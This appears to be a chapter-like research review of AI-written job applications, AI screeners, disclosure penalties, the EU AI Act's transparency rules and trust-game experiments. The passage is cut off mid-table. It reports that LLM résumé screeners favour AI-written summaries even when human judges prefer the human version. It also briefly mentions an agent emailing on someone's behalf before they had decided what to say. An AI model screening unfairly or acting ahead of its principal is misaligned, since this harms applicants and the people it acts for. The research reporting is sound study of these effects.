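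## Job applications written by AI and read by AI

Writing job applications with AI also saves time, but the time applicants spent was part of what made an application useful to employers, because a letter tailored to the job showed that the applicant had read the advertisement and thought about it. Hiring offers the best field data on what happens when AI does that work, because online job platforms record every application and its outcome. These data cover applicants who write with AI, while the evidence on AI that reads applications comes from experiments in which nobody was competing for a real job.

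### Why a tailored letter told employers something

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how applicants can credibly show an ability that employers cannot see. A signal is credible if it takes able applicants less time, effort or money than it takes others, so that only able applicants find it worth sending.

Suppose a shop needs someone to repair its online checkout. A working checkout is worth $300 to the shop. The shop pays the agreed price even if the repair fails. Two programmers apply, and their profiles look equally good.

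| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful repair | 90% | 50% |
| Price | $150 | $130 |
| Cost of writing a tailored letter before AI | $2 | $10 |
| Cost of a tailored letter with AI | $0 | $0 |

A tailored letter is worth $5 to either programmer because it improves their chances of being hired. Nadia has repaired checkouts before and can explain the likely fault in a couple of minutes, so she tailors hers. Tom would have to read about the subject first, which would take more than $5 worth of his time, so he sends his stock letter. The shop knows from experience that people who tailor their letters tend to be like Nadia. It hires her because, on average, her work is worth $270 (90 percent of $300), which is $120 more than she charges, while Tom's is worth $150, only $20 more than he charges.

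Once AI makes tailored letters free, both programmers send one, and both letters are better than the one Nadia used to write. The shop can no longer tell the two apart by their letters, so it assumes each has the average chance of success, 70 percent. Each programmer's work now seems worth $210. Tom charges less, so the shop hires him and expects to gain $80, although the average gain from hiring him is still $20. A shop that had learned to distrust low prices might avoid this mistake, but the letters would not help it do so.

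### What happened on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, the economists Galdin and Silbert studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They analyzed about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

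To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model from Meta score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the job details and understood the job's complexity. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and proposals that nearly duplicated another by the same person got no points on them. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

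Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Freelancers took about a minute and a half on average between opening a job post and applying, and the same person's proposals scored higher when they took longer. Those who took longer were also more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. A score one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26. A proposal's general quality had no detectable effect on whom employers hired, so they seem to have valued the tailoring in particular.

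By the spring and summer of 2024, the same advantage was worth only $15. Scores no longer predicted whether a hired freelancer would do the job well, although the time spent on the application still did. Freelancer.com introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. The tool's proposals that took longer tended to score lower.

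Unlike Nadia's and Tom's letters, the real proposals did not become alike. Their scores varied more than before but no longer showed who had made an effort.

These findings come from records of what people did, but the paper's best-known figures come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to the market before ChatGPT, then calculated who would get the jobs if employers could learn nothing from proposals and all else stayed the same. In this simulated market, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. As in the example, abler freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they won fewer jobs when employers chose largely on price. Wages fell by 5 percent, which roughly offset the loss to employers as a group from weaker hires.

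The 19 percent drop comes from a simulation, and nobody has observed it in a real market. In mid-2024 employers still valued a better proposal more than half as much as they used to, so the real market had not changed as much as the simulated one. The share of jobs that freelancers completed was also 99 percent of its earlier level. That gives no sign that employers were hiring much weaker freelancers, though AI may have hidden a decline by helping weaker freelancers with the coding itself.

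Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the platform's writing tool more directly, using more than 5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. Employers could not see who had used the tool. After its launch, the link between tailoring an application to the job and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52 percent, and experienced employers adjusted most. Employers relied more on freelancers' records instead, and the link between a freelancer's reputation score and hearing back grew by 22 percent.

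Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages. This is some evidence against the simulated fall in wages, but their data end five months after the tool's launch, and freelancers used it for only 17 percent of applications in that time.

### AI screeners and AI-written text

Some employers now have AI score applications before a person sees them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether such screeners favour AI-written text. The researchers took 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were widespread and had several models write a new opening summary for each. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one without being told which was which.

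After adjusting for measurable differences in quality, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models would pick their own summaries more often than human-written ones, by 67 to 82 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 82 points, would pick its own about 91 times in 100. The researchers also compared three models with human judges, and these models kept choosing their own summaries even when the judges thought the human version was better.

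Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but much of it may be a preference for AI text in general. GPT-4o chose summaries by a DeepSeek model over its own. Preferences for one model's text over another's were also weaker and less consistent than preferences for AI text over human text.

To estimate the practical effect, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists. Five candidates each had a human-written and an AI-written version of their résumé, and four of the ten versions were selected. The AI versions were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be selected, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

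Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82 to 61 percent and a Meta model's from 79 to 30 percent. Having GPT-4o vote alongside two small models reduced the preference to 30 percent. But small models may be less biased partly because they choose more randomly, which an employer would not want.

These experiments compared short summaries without the rest of the résumé. Style might matter less when a screener sees more evidence, and a later study suggests that it does. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, then had nine of those models score the letters. Every letter was AI-written, so the study could only find preferences between models. The screeners favoured letters from Google's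 Gemini 3.5 Flash and marked down those from two small models that people can run for free on a laptop. When the screeners could also see the candidate's résumé, the advantage of Gemini's letters shrank by almost three quarters.

Pagan and colleagues then calculated how many strong candidates could lose a place on the shortlist because of the tool they used. In the worst combination, all 25 stronger candidates used one of the small models and all 25 weaker ones used a model from DeepSeek. About two of the stronger candidates lost their places because of their tool, and random variation in the scores displaced about two more. Real applicants would not divide so neatly, so the usual effect should be smaller, but rejected candidates could not know that their choice of tool had mattered.

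The screeners gave the most weight to how closely a letter matched the job advertisement. Employers on Freelancer.com gave such tailoring much less weight once AI had made it easy. An AI screener may keep rewarding tailored letters unless someone adjusts it, which would give applicants good reason to tailor their letters more. Nobody has yet followed real applicants through a process with AI on both sides to see whether this happens.

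### Able people who write badly

The old signal was unfair to people who were good at a job but bad at writing about it. If Nadia had to write in her third language, a tailored letter might have taken her as much effort as it took Tom. The shop would then have received two stock letters and hired the cheaper applicant. AI could help someone like her explain what she knows.

There is good evidence that help with wording gets people jobs. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) reports a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market. A randomly chosen group got software that pointed out errors in their résumés and suggested corrections. Employers hired this group more often, and the weakest writers' résumés improved most. According to Cui and colleagues, this did not make employers less satisfied. But the software only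 corrected what people had written, whereas a chatbot can also tailor a letter to the job, which used to show that the applicant understood it.

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) argue in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI makes experts easier to identify if it improves their writing much more than other people's, but harder to identify if it helps everyone about equally.

In one study, 343 people wrote pitches for a job or a start-up, both in a field they had worked in and in one they had not. They wrote each pitch alone and then revised it with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing read the pitches and estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

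ChatGPT made the evaluators' judgements 4 to 9 percent less accurate on most measures, though their average squared error hardly changed. But it made their judgements of writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts in this group knew enough of their field's vocabulary to use ChatGPT well, while non-experts struggled with both the subject and the language.

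The overall loss of accuracy may have been small because the evaluators were already inaccurate without ChatGPT. Their average squared error without it was about 0.30, higher than the 0.25 they would have got by answering "50 percent" every time.

In two field experiments, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' application letters the most but did not bring them more interview invitations. The AI mainly improved standard passages that recruiters give little weight.

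Applicants may do better if they revise what the AI writes. On Freelancer.com, the same person was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing an AI draft. The editing may have improved the proposal, or people may have spent longer on applications for jobs that suited them.

### Tests, interviews and references

Employers can replace the lost information with evidence that AI cannot easily produce for every applicant. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, evaluators were willing to pay about $39 for outside evidence, such as a background check, when writers had used ChatGPT, compared with $37 otherwise.

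Reputation scores on Freelancer.com work somewhat like references, since they come from a worker's past clients. Newcomers have no scores yet, so employers who rely on them may shut out able beginners. Galdin and Silbert suggest more short trial contracts, which let employers see the work itself.

Interviews and tests are open to beginners too. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior programming job either to ordinary résumé screening or to an invitation to a video interview with an AI, which included a short coding task. Recruiters chose 35 people from each group for a final interview with a person who did not know which group they came from. Of those chosen from the AI interview group, 54 percent passed, compared with 34 percent of those from the résumé group.

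This evidence is promising but weak. With only 70 finalists, the difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 12 points, so it could be due to chance. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer. Only 24 percent of the people invited to the AI interview completed it. Applicants at home may also use AI to help with their answers.

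A test also cannot show how much someone wants the job. A professor writing in Knowledge at Wharton points out that applicants need to signal their interest as well as their quality. A strict limit on applications could help, because each application would use up a chance to apply elsewhere. Freelancer.com's limits are loose for members who pay. When Cui and colleagues studied the site, free members could apply for six jobs a month, while those who paid $8.95 could apply for 100.

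### Apologies, condolences and letters to politicians

Galdin and Silbert expect AI to do the most harm where people write to persuade and readers judge them by their effort. They think AI could help where people write only to inform, as when an employer describes a job. The evidence for this is mixed so far. Cui and colleagues cite a study in which AI help with job descriptions led employers to post more jobs but not to make more hires.

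Letters to politicians are the closest parallel to job applications. The reader usually does not know the writer and has many other letters to read, and the effort put into a letter shows how much the writer cares. Once AI can write a detailed personal letter, someone who is mildly annoyed about a housing policy can send one as easily as someone who may lose their home. Politicians may also receive far more letters, just as the average number of applications per job on Freelancer.com rose from 29 to 63 after ChatGPT's release. They could give more weight to who attends public meetings, but that favours people with free evenings. Wright, one of Cowgill's co-authors, told Columbia Business School that their findings are relevant even to politics. However, their experiment was about recognising expertise, while a voter's letter mostly shows how strongly the voter feels.

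Condolences differ from job applications because the reader usually knows the sender. A widow who receives a polished note from an old friend can judge it against twenty years of friendship, so AI help hides less from her than it hid from employers. Condolence letters also don't compete with each other, so a clumsy writer who gets help does not put anyone else at a disadvantage.

But effort matters more in personal messages. Employers never wanted applicants to make an effort for its own sake, so if a coding test identifies Nadia just as well, the employer loses nothing by ignoring her letter. If Battisti is right that people must do the thinking behind an apology themselves, Jamie's apology to Kia has no such substitute. Months of better behaviour might convince Kia that Jamie is sorry, but Jamie would still owe Kia an apology.

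## How people judge a sender who used AI

Jamie's apology can seem hollow to Kia only if Kia learns, or guesses, that ChatGPT wrote it. Disclosure means telling the recipient that AI wrote or helped write a message. The AI penalty is how much lower readers rate a message or its sender when they know or believe that the sender used AI. Researchers have mostly studied readers who know that AI was used. Readers who only suspect it react less strongly, and many never think of it.

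### Readers who know

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), showed each participant one message from someone named JT in favour of remote work. Some read it as a work email and others as a social media post, with the tone adapted to each format. Each participant then learned either that JT had written it alone, that JT had used a tool such as ChatGPT to help refine and present JT's thoughts, or that the tool had written it without JT's help or oversight. The main analysis covers the 547 people who correctly identified the author. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how trustworthy JT seemed and how likely they would be to use the information to form their own opinion.

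| Who wrote the message | Trust in JT (email) | Trust in JT (social post) | Would use the information (email) | Would use the information (social post) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 | 5.55 | 5.20 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 | 5.46 | 4.74 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 | 4.23 | 4.30 |

When AI did all the writing, trust in JT was about 1.1 standard deviations lower in both settings, a large effect. When AI only helped, trust was about 0.7 standard deviations lower on social media but not detectably different for the email. Sahebi and colleagues suggest that people look for personal expression on social media and for usefulness at work. That is plausible, but the study used only one message per setting, so the difference between settings could also come from the wording.

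The version in which AI wrote the message alone is an extreme case. If JT had no part in writing it, readers have little reason to think it expresses JT's views, so it is partly sensible for them to trust JT less. Readers also seem to mind AI less when it contributes less to the message. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* describes an experiment on apologies by Glikson and Asscher, in which the penalty was smaller if the sender had used AI only to translate or correct grammar.

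Readers can't tell from a bare "AI" label how much the tool did, and they may assume the worst. According to Sahebi and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi found that people rated news headlines with an AI label as less accurate because they assumed that no human had overseen them. A sender who wants to be honest and still be judged as favorably as possible should therefore say what the AI did. This may not work for every kind of writing. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,000 participants. Nothing the researchers tried, including presenting the work as a collaboration, reliably reduced the penalty for using AI.

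### The disclosure paradox

Sahebi and colleagues also asked all their participants about AI in general. On average, they rated the importance of disclosing AI help at 5.40 out of 7, where 4 was neutral. They also predicted that a disclosure would not make them view a text more negatively, with an average of 4.17, where 4 meant no change. Yet participants in the same study trusted JT less after learning that AI had written the message. Sahebi and colleagues call this contrast between what people say and how they react the disclosure paradox.

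People can want disclosure and still react badly to it, just as people often want ingredients listed on food so that they can avoid some of them. It is more surprising that people mispredict their own reactions, and the evidence for that is indirect. The general question was about someone who had used AI to help write a text. The prediction was about right for the work email, since AI help led to no detectable loss of trust, but wrong for the social media post. The largest penalty was for messages that AI wrote alone, which the question did not cover.

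Sahebi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the paradox by comparing general attitudes with reactions to particular messages. Researchers could test it directly by describing a message and its disclosure to one group, asking them how they would rate the sender, and comparing their predictions with the ratings of people who read both.

### Alex's emails

*Blissful (A)Ignorance*, by Zhu and Molnar, compares readers who know whether the sender used AI, readers who are unsure, and readers who have no reason to think of AI. In the first experiment, 647 American adults imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you from a close friend, an application to work as a nanny, a cover letter from a data analyst, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, with minimal editing by the researchers.

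Zhu and Molnar told one group that Alex had written every word of the email, another that AI had written it and Alex had changed nothing, and a third that either could be true. The remaining participants read the email with no mention of AI, as people usually do. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score.

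People who believed AI had written the email rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower than people who read the same email and believed Alex had written it, which is a very large difference. Those who knew that either Alex or AI could have written it rated Alex only 0.43 standard deviations lower. Those who heard nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as those who believed Alex had written it.

Zhu and Molnar used these ratings to estimate how strongly the uncertain readers suspected AI. They assumed that such a reader averages the ratings for a human author and an AI author, weighting each by how likely it seems. The combined score was 0.39 for a human author, −0.94 for AI and 0.13 under uncertainty. The uncertain score is about a fifth of the way from the human score to the AI score, which implies that these readers saw a 19 percent chance of AI. The same calculation for readers who heard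 nothing about AI gives a chance of zero, or about 6 percent at most after allowing for sampling error. But people may not average in this way. Some may think AI quite likely and still give Alex the benefit of the doubt.

The article published in *Computers in Human Behavior* adds a second experiment. It took place seven months later with 654 other Americans, according to Dolan (2026) in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*. The messages this time included texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, a dating profile and a social media post about an internship. Again, people who heard nothing about AI judged the sender as if a human had written the message.

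Participants in this experiment also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had spent and how accurately the text reflected the sender's feelings. All three estimates were lower when participants believed AI had written the text. Differences in perceived mental effort and accuracy statistically accounted for the whole penalty. This supports the idea that readers treat effort as evidence of sincerity, although readers who already think badly of a sender may also assume the sender made less effort.

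Both experiments used imaginary senders and messages written entirely by AI. Participants lost nothing by rating Alex harshly, so experiments in which people risk money on a sender test trust better.

### Why readers don't think of AI

Inexperience with AI does not seem to explain why people were so unsuspecting. In the first experiment, 46 percent of participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. Molnar reports in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day penalised disclosed AI use slightly less than others did, but were no more suspicious when nobody mentioned AI.

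A better explanation is that readers don't think of the possibility that the sender used AI. Readers who heard nothing about AI knew no more about the email's author than the uncertain readers did, but only the uncertain readers, whom the researchers had reminded of AI, judged Alex less favorably. Zhu and Molnar compare this with research by Molnar and others during the Covid-19 pandemic. People who heard that someone was dining indoors, with no mention of vaccination, thought it as safe as if that person had been vaccinated. They became more critical once the researchers prompted them to think about vaccination.

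The sender's name probably strengthens the assumption that a human wrote the message. Similarly, Corti and Gillespie's participants tended to assume that a woman repeating a chatbot's words had thought of them herself. Some people kept assuming a human author even after researchers told them otherwise. In the study by Sahebi and colleagues, 22 percent of those who read that AI alone had written JT's message failed the question about who wrote it, compared with 4 percent when JT was the author. Three quarters of that 22 percent said a human had written it. Many of them may not have been paying attention, but if so, their default answer was "a human".

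Zhu and Molnar call uninformed readers' impressions "overly positive". That is true of their experiment, in which AI had written every email, but less clearly true of ordinary email. Their participants had used AI for messages on an average of only 2.25 days out of 14, and presumably wrote other messages themselves on those days. When they took part in late 2024, a reader who assumed that a person had written an email would usually have been right. That assumption becomes less reliable as more people use agents like Muse and Dots.

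These results also change how to interpret other laboratory studies. When researchers tell every participant who wrote a message, they learn how people react to finding out about AI, but little about how people react when senders don't disclose it. Even asking readers whether they suspect AI could make them suspect it. To study ordinary reading, researchers therefore need to save all questions about AI until after the ratings, as Zhu and Molnar did for the group that was told nothing about it.

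### What people expect of others

When researchers ask directly, people say that others will use AI a lot. Purcell and colleagues showed 477 British and 765 American adults examples of tools that alter text, voice or video. On a scale from 0 to 100, Americans on average rated other people's likelihood of using the tools at 71 and their own at 40. The study, first released as a preprint in 2023, has since appeared in the British Journal of Psychology with the same samples and average ratings (Setionago, 2026, *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*).

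The preprint concluded that people overestimate others' use, but the researchers did not measure how much anyone used the tools. Participants may instead have underestimated their own future use, or been reluctant to admit to it. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, participants guessed that 42 percent of Americans had ever used AI to write or edit a message, slightly below the share of the sample who had done so in just two weeks. People who take paid surveys online may use AI more than average, so the guess could still have been accurate. Participants put the figure for their own friends, relatives and close colleagues at only 34 percent. Perhaps people expect AI use from "others" in general but not from the friend whose email they are reading, though no one has tested this directly.

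Purcell and colleagues also concluded that people expect others to use AI less responsibly than they would themselves, because expected use followed acceptability less closely for other people than for participants themselves. Among Americans, each additional point of acceptability went with 0.78 points more expected use for themselves, but only 0.34 for others. But participants rated acceptability by their own standards, so the weaker link for others may only mean that they assumed other people's standards differ. They were also slightly stricter with themselves, rating the acceptability of their own use at 53 out of 100 and other people's at 58.

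People objected to secret AI use mainly when they compared it with open use. British participants rated both, and found open use clearly more acceptable (3.41 out of 5, compared with 2.72 for secret use). Each American participant rated only one kind, and the averages were 57 out of 100 for open use and 54 for secret use, a difference that could be due to chance. All these data come from 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the self-other gap may have changed since.

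### The incentive to say nothing

In the experiments, readers thought less of senders when they learned that the senders had used AI, but not when they were told nothing about it. Molnar told Dolan that heavy users of AI can therefore seem more articulate than people who write for themselves, unless they admit to using it, and suggested that they have little reason to do so.

This may lead people to keep quiet, but that is an inference, since no participant in these studies had to decide whether to disclose anything. The inference has some support from workplaces. Sahebi and colleagues cite reports of employees who hide their AI use because they fear managers will question their effort or competence.

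Researchers at the University of Arizona found that being exposed as having used AI seems to damage trust even more than disclosing it does. But senders may still do better by staying silent. Suppose that a sender would lose 10 points of trust by disclosing and 15 by being exposed. Silence is then the better choice unless the chance of exposure is above two in three, and for an ordinary email it is probably far lower.

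Widespread silence about AI use could eventually make readers suspicious of everyone, though researchers have not yet tested this prediction. If readers started to wonder about AI whenever they opened an email, they would also rate people who write their own messages lower. The uncertain readers' ratings suggest that the drop would be moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Honest writers could add that they wrote every word, but so could anyone else. In an experiment that PsyPost describes, people who thought a chat partner was using AI-suggested replies rated that partner as less cooperative, even when they were mistaken. Sahebi and colleagues warn that people could also dismiss an opponent's argument by calling it AI-written without evidence.

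Heavy AI users were no more suspicious than others, which is evidence against this prediction because it suggests that familiarity alone doesn't make people wary. But suspicion has already spread in universities. Molnar told Dolan that detecting AI is now part of the job for most instructors, and that some see it in work that may be entirely human. Molnar and Zhu are testing whether high stakes or bad personal experiences make people more watchful. If bad experiences do, suspicion should grow as more people are caught using AI, even if most AI use stays hidden.

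### What the EU requires

A legal duty to disclose AI use could remove the advantage senders gain by not mentioning it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, on transparency, has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning.

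On this interpretation, Ana does not have to tell Ben that an assistant wrote her message about the flat, because the Act places no disclosure duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Even if she were writing for work, she would not have to label the message. That duty applies only to AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and the guidelines do not count private correspondence as published. A separate rule requires AI systems to identify themselves to people who interact with them directly, but Ben is interacting with Ana, who reviewed the draft and sent it.

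The company that provides Ana's assistant does have to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. Companies whose systems were on the market before August had until December 2 to comply, and according to the law firm Paul Weiss, they have until February 2, 2027 to make watermark detection work across different systems. Spelling corrections, light polishing and translations are exempt, but summaries and rewrites that change the meaning are not. Both the draft that turned Ana's "not sure" into a yes and the summary Ben read would therefore need a mark. Ben would still have to check the message with a detection tool to learn that AI was used, and he is unlikely to do that if the possibility doesn't occur to him.

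The rules are stricter for delegates. If Ana's assistant had written to Ben on its own, its provider would have had to design it to disclose that it was an AI and that it was acting for Ana. The European Commission gives the example of an email with an AI label at the top. Ana's personal exemption would not cover the provider, which could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. In the EU, the email that Instinct sent while Bhatia was still deciding what to say would need such a disclosure. Naming the principal gives recipients part of what Kgomo asked for, but not a way to reach someone who can stop the agent. Neither the disclosure rule nor the marking rule applies when two delegates exchange messages that no person will read.

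For a private message, disclosure to the recipient therefore depends largely on whether a person properly reviews and sends it. Under the guidelines, the mere possibility of human review is not enough to avoid the duty to disclose. But a user who reads the draft and presses "send" can lawfully leave the label off, and the AI penalty gives them a reason to do so.

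## Whether people trust each other less when AI helps them communicate

Researchers can also measure trust with real money. In a trust game, one person decides how much to give another person, who may keep it.

Suppose Maya has $10 and a stranger, Leo, has nothing. She can send him any part of her money, and the researchers triple what she sends. Leo then decides how much, if anything, to give back. If Maya sends $6, Leo receives $18. If he returns half, she finishes with $13 (the $4 she kept plus $9) and he has $9. If he returns nothing, she is left with $4. Maya gains only if Leo returns more than a third of what he receives.

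The amount she sends therefore reflects how fairly she expects him to behave. It also depends on how generous she is and how she feels about risk, but those differences average out when researchers randomly assign many people to conditions.

### A message before the money

In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), the second player wrote to the first before any money was sent, to persuade them to send more. The two experiments included 1,637 Americans in total. The first player had ten points worth 10 cents each, and so risked at most $1 per game. About half of the second players wrote alone, while the rest had autocomplete built on GPT-3.5.

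In the first experiment, 94 people wrote messages and 602 others each read one. The researchers told some readers that the writer could use AI, others that the writer could not, and the rest only that the writer might have used it. The three groups did not differ detectably in how many points they sent, how much they said they trusted the writer, or how competent, kind and honest they thought the writer was. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival explanations fit the data, favoured "no effect" by 37 to 1 for stated trust but only 4 to 1 for points sent, so a small effect on points remains possible.

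The second experiment also varied whether the 448 writers expected readers to learn who had AI. Each of the 493 readers then played eight games, at least one of them for real money, with four AI-assisted writers and four who wrote alone. Some readers were told who had AI and others were not. Neither expected nor actual disclosure made a detectable difference to trust. Readers sent slightly fewer points to writers with AI, but AI accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation, and readers did not report trusting those writers less.

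Readers were told only that a writer had access to AI, not how much the writer had used it. Most writers with access either took very little from it or let it write nearly everything. In both experiments, messages with a larger share of AI words tended to receive fewer points, although in the first experiment this could be due to chance. The average effect was small, but it may be larger for people who let AI write the whole message. People who accept every suggestion may also be less persuasive writers even without AI.

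The AI-assisted messages were longer and warmer than the others, but they contained fewer numbers and scored slightly lower on a software measure of authentic language. Numbers may matter in this game because "I'll send back 15" is a commitment, unlike "let's both win."

### Trust per minute

Purcell and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing the trust a message earned by the time its writer spent on it. A one-minute message that earns 5 points of trust is therefore twice as efficient as a two-minute message that earns the same. In the first experiment, writers with AI were clearly more efficient only when readers did not know whether the writers had AI. In the larger second experiment, writers with AI were substantially more efficient whether or not this was disclosed.

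AI-assisted writers earned no more points than the others, so their only advantage was the time they saved. Measured by points per minute, a one-minute message that earns 3 points beats a two-minute message that earns 5, even though its writer earns fewer points. Someone writing a single message to a stranger may be glad of the spare minute, but someone who writes hundreds could use the time to write hundreds more, as applicants on Freelancer.com seem to have done. An experiment in which each reader sees a handful of messages cannot show how readers would respond to so many.

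### Promises from ChatGPT

In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) used a simpler trust game with 1,082 people to measure both how much people trusted each other and whether that trust was deserved. If the first player declines to trust, both receive £1.25. If the first player trusts, the second can either keep £3.50 and leave the first with nothing, or take £2.50 and roll a die that gives the first player a five-in-six chance of £3. A first player who gets nothing cannot tell whether the second player was selfish or the roll was unlucky.

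One group could not communicate. In another, the second player could write a message. In a third, the second player could write a message or pick one of five promises written by ChatGPT. First players in this group knew that the promises were available but not whether they had received one. The last column of the table is calculated from the game's payoffs.

| Messages available | Second players who promised to roll | First players who trusted | Second players who rolled | Average payoff from trusting |
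|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42% | 46% | £1.14 |
| Own words | 56% | 56% | 66% | £1.66 |
| Own words or ChatGPT's | 82% | 51% | 76% | £1.89 |

In an experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues, players made more promises when they could use ones ChatGPT had already written. Other players were slightly less likely to trust someone who made a promise (57 percent did, compared with 62 percent when people wrote all the promises), but overall trust was about the same in the two groups. People kept ChatGPT's promises as often as their own, about 78 percent of the time, although the researchers had expected untrustworthy players to be the ones who used ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT's promises were available, trusting paid £1.89 on average, compared with a guaranteed £1.25 for not trusting, so the half who chose not to trust were, if anything, too suspicious.

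Silence hurt trust more when ChatGPT's promises were available. Only 9 of the 32 first players who received no message in that condition chose to trust. The sample is small, but the reaction makes sense, because a person who won't click on a promise seems not to intend to keep one. If the effect holds more widely, people who prefer not to use an assistant may come under pressure to send something anyway.

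### Suggested replies in a live conversation

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), 219 pairs of online workers chatted for about seven minutes, whereas a trust game allows one message and no reply. Each pair had to agree on three ways that Mechanical Turk, the site where they found work, could better handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly assigned each person, separately from their partner, to see or not see Google's "smart replies", short ready-made answers that the user can tap to send. Nobody knew whether their partner had them.

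Smart replies made up about 14 percent of messages, and people who had them sent 10 percent more messages per minute. People felt closer to partners who used more smart replies and rated those partners as more cooperative. The researchers based this estimate on who was randomly given smart replies, so it does not simply reflect friendlier people using more of them. People also wrote more positively when their partner used more smart replies, even in messages they typed themselves.

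Suspected use was associated with the opposite result. After the chat, the researchers explained smart replies and asked people how often their partner had used them. The more people suspected their partner of using them, the less cooperative and more domineering they found the partner, and the less close they felt, regardless of actual use. Actual use explained only about 5 percent of the variation in suspicion, so many people must have wrongly suspected their partner. But this part of the study was not randomised, so the bad impression may have caused the suspicion. Someone whose partner was curt, for example, may have concluded afterwards that the replies came from a machine.

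*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) summarises an experiment by Argyle and others in which a language model suggested more polite and validating ways to phrase a political argument. According to the summary, partners rated the conversations more highly, and their positions on the policy did not systematically shift.

### More trust in people who used AI

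In the most recent of these trust games, people trusted writers more when AI was used and nobody mentioned it. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals, such as compulsory Covid-19 vaccination. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version, which the person could edit. In June 2026, 802 new readers played four rounds of a trust game with the writers, and in each round they had 20p to send or keep. On average, they sent 1.56p more to writers whose paragraph came from an AI.

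The extra trust was greater when the AI had changed the author's apparent character more. It rose from 0.58p where readers' impressions of the two versions were similar to 2.49p where they were very different. Weak writers probably account for part of this gap, because AI changed impressions most for people whose own paragraphs had come across poorly.

In the main study, the AI versions made writers seem much better informed, more confident, friendlier and more educated. They also made the writers' opinions seem more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100, which most writers said they would not want. Yet writers left the AI's paragraph unedited 77 percent of the time, and warning them about such changes did not make them edit more. When the researchers had software pick the draft closest to each person's real position, the exaggeration fell by more than half. Fewer writers then preferred the AI's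 version to their own, probably because the selected drafts also made them sound less confident.

This increase in trust is real, since readers risked money on it. But it may not be deserved, because a clearer paragraph about vaccination is little evidence that its author will share 60p with a stranger.

### Retouched faces and avatars

Video shows the eyes and facial expressions that many people think give liars away, and text does not. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) showed 2,000 Americans six clips each, about 40 seconds long, of people describing someone they knew. Half of the stories were lies. The researchers left some clips unaltered and ran others through Microsoft Teams, either to smooth the skin, adjust the lighting and replace the background, or to replace the speaker with an animated avatar made to resemble them.

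In one experiment, each participant saw only one kind of video. In the other, each saw two of every kind, which is more like a real meeting. The table gives trust and confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means "moderately".

| Participant saw | Video | Trust in speaker | Confidence in own judgement | Judged truthful | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind | Original | 0.51 | 0.56 | 59.9% | 52.3% |
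| One kind | Retouched | 0.50 | 0.57 | 58.1% | 51.1% |
| One kind | Avatar | 0.49 | 0.55 | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| A mixture | Original | 0.50 | 0.57 | 59.7% | 54.1% |
| A mixture | Retouched | 0.48 | 0.56 | 57.6% | 52.2% |
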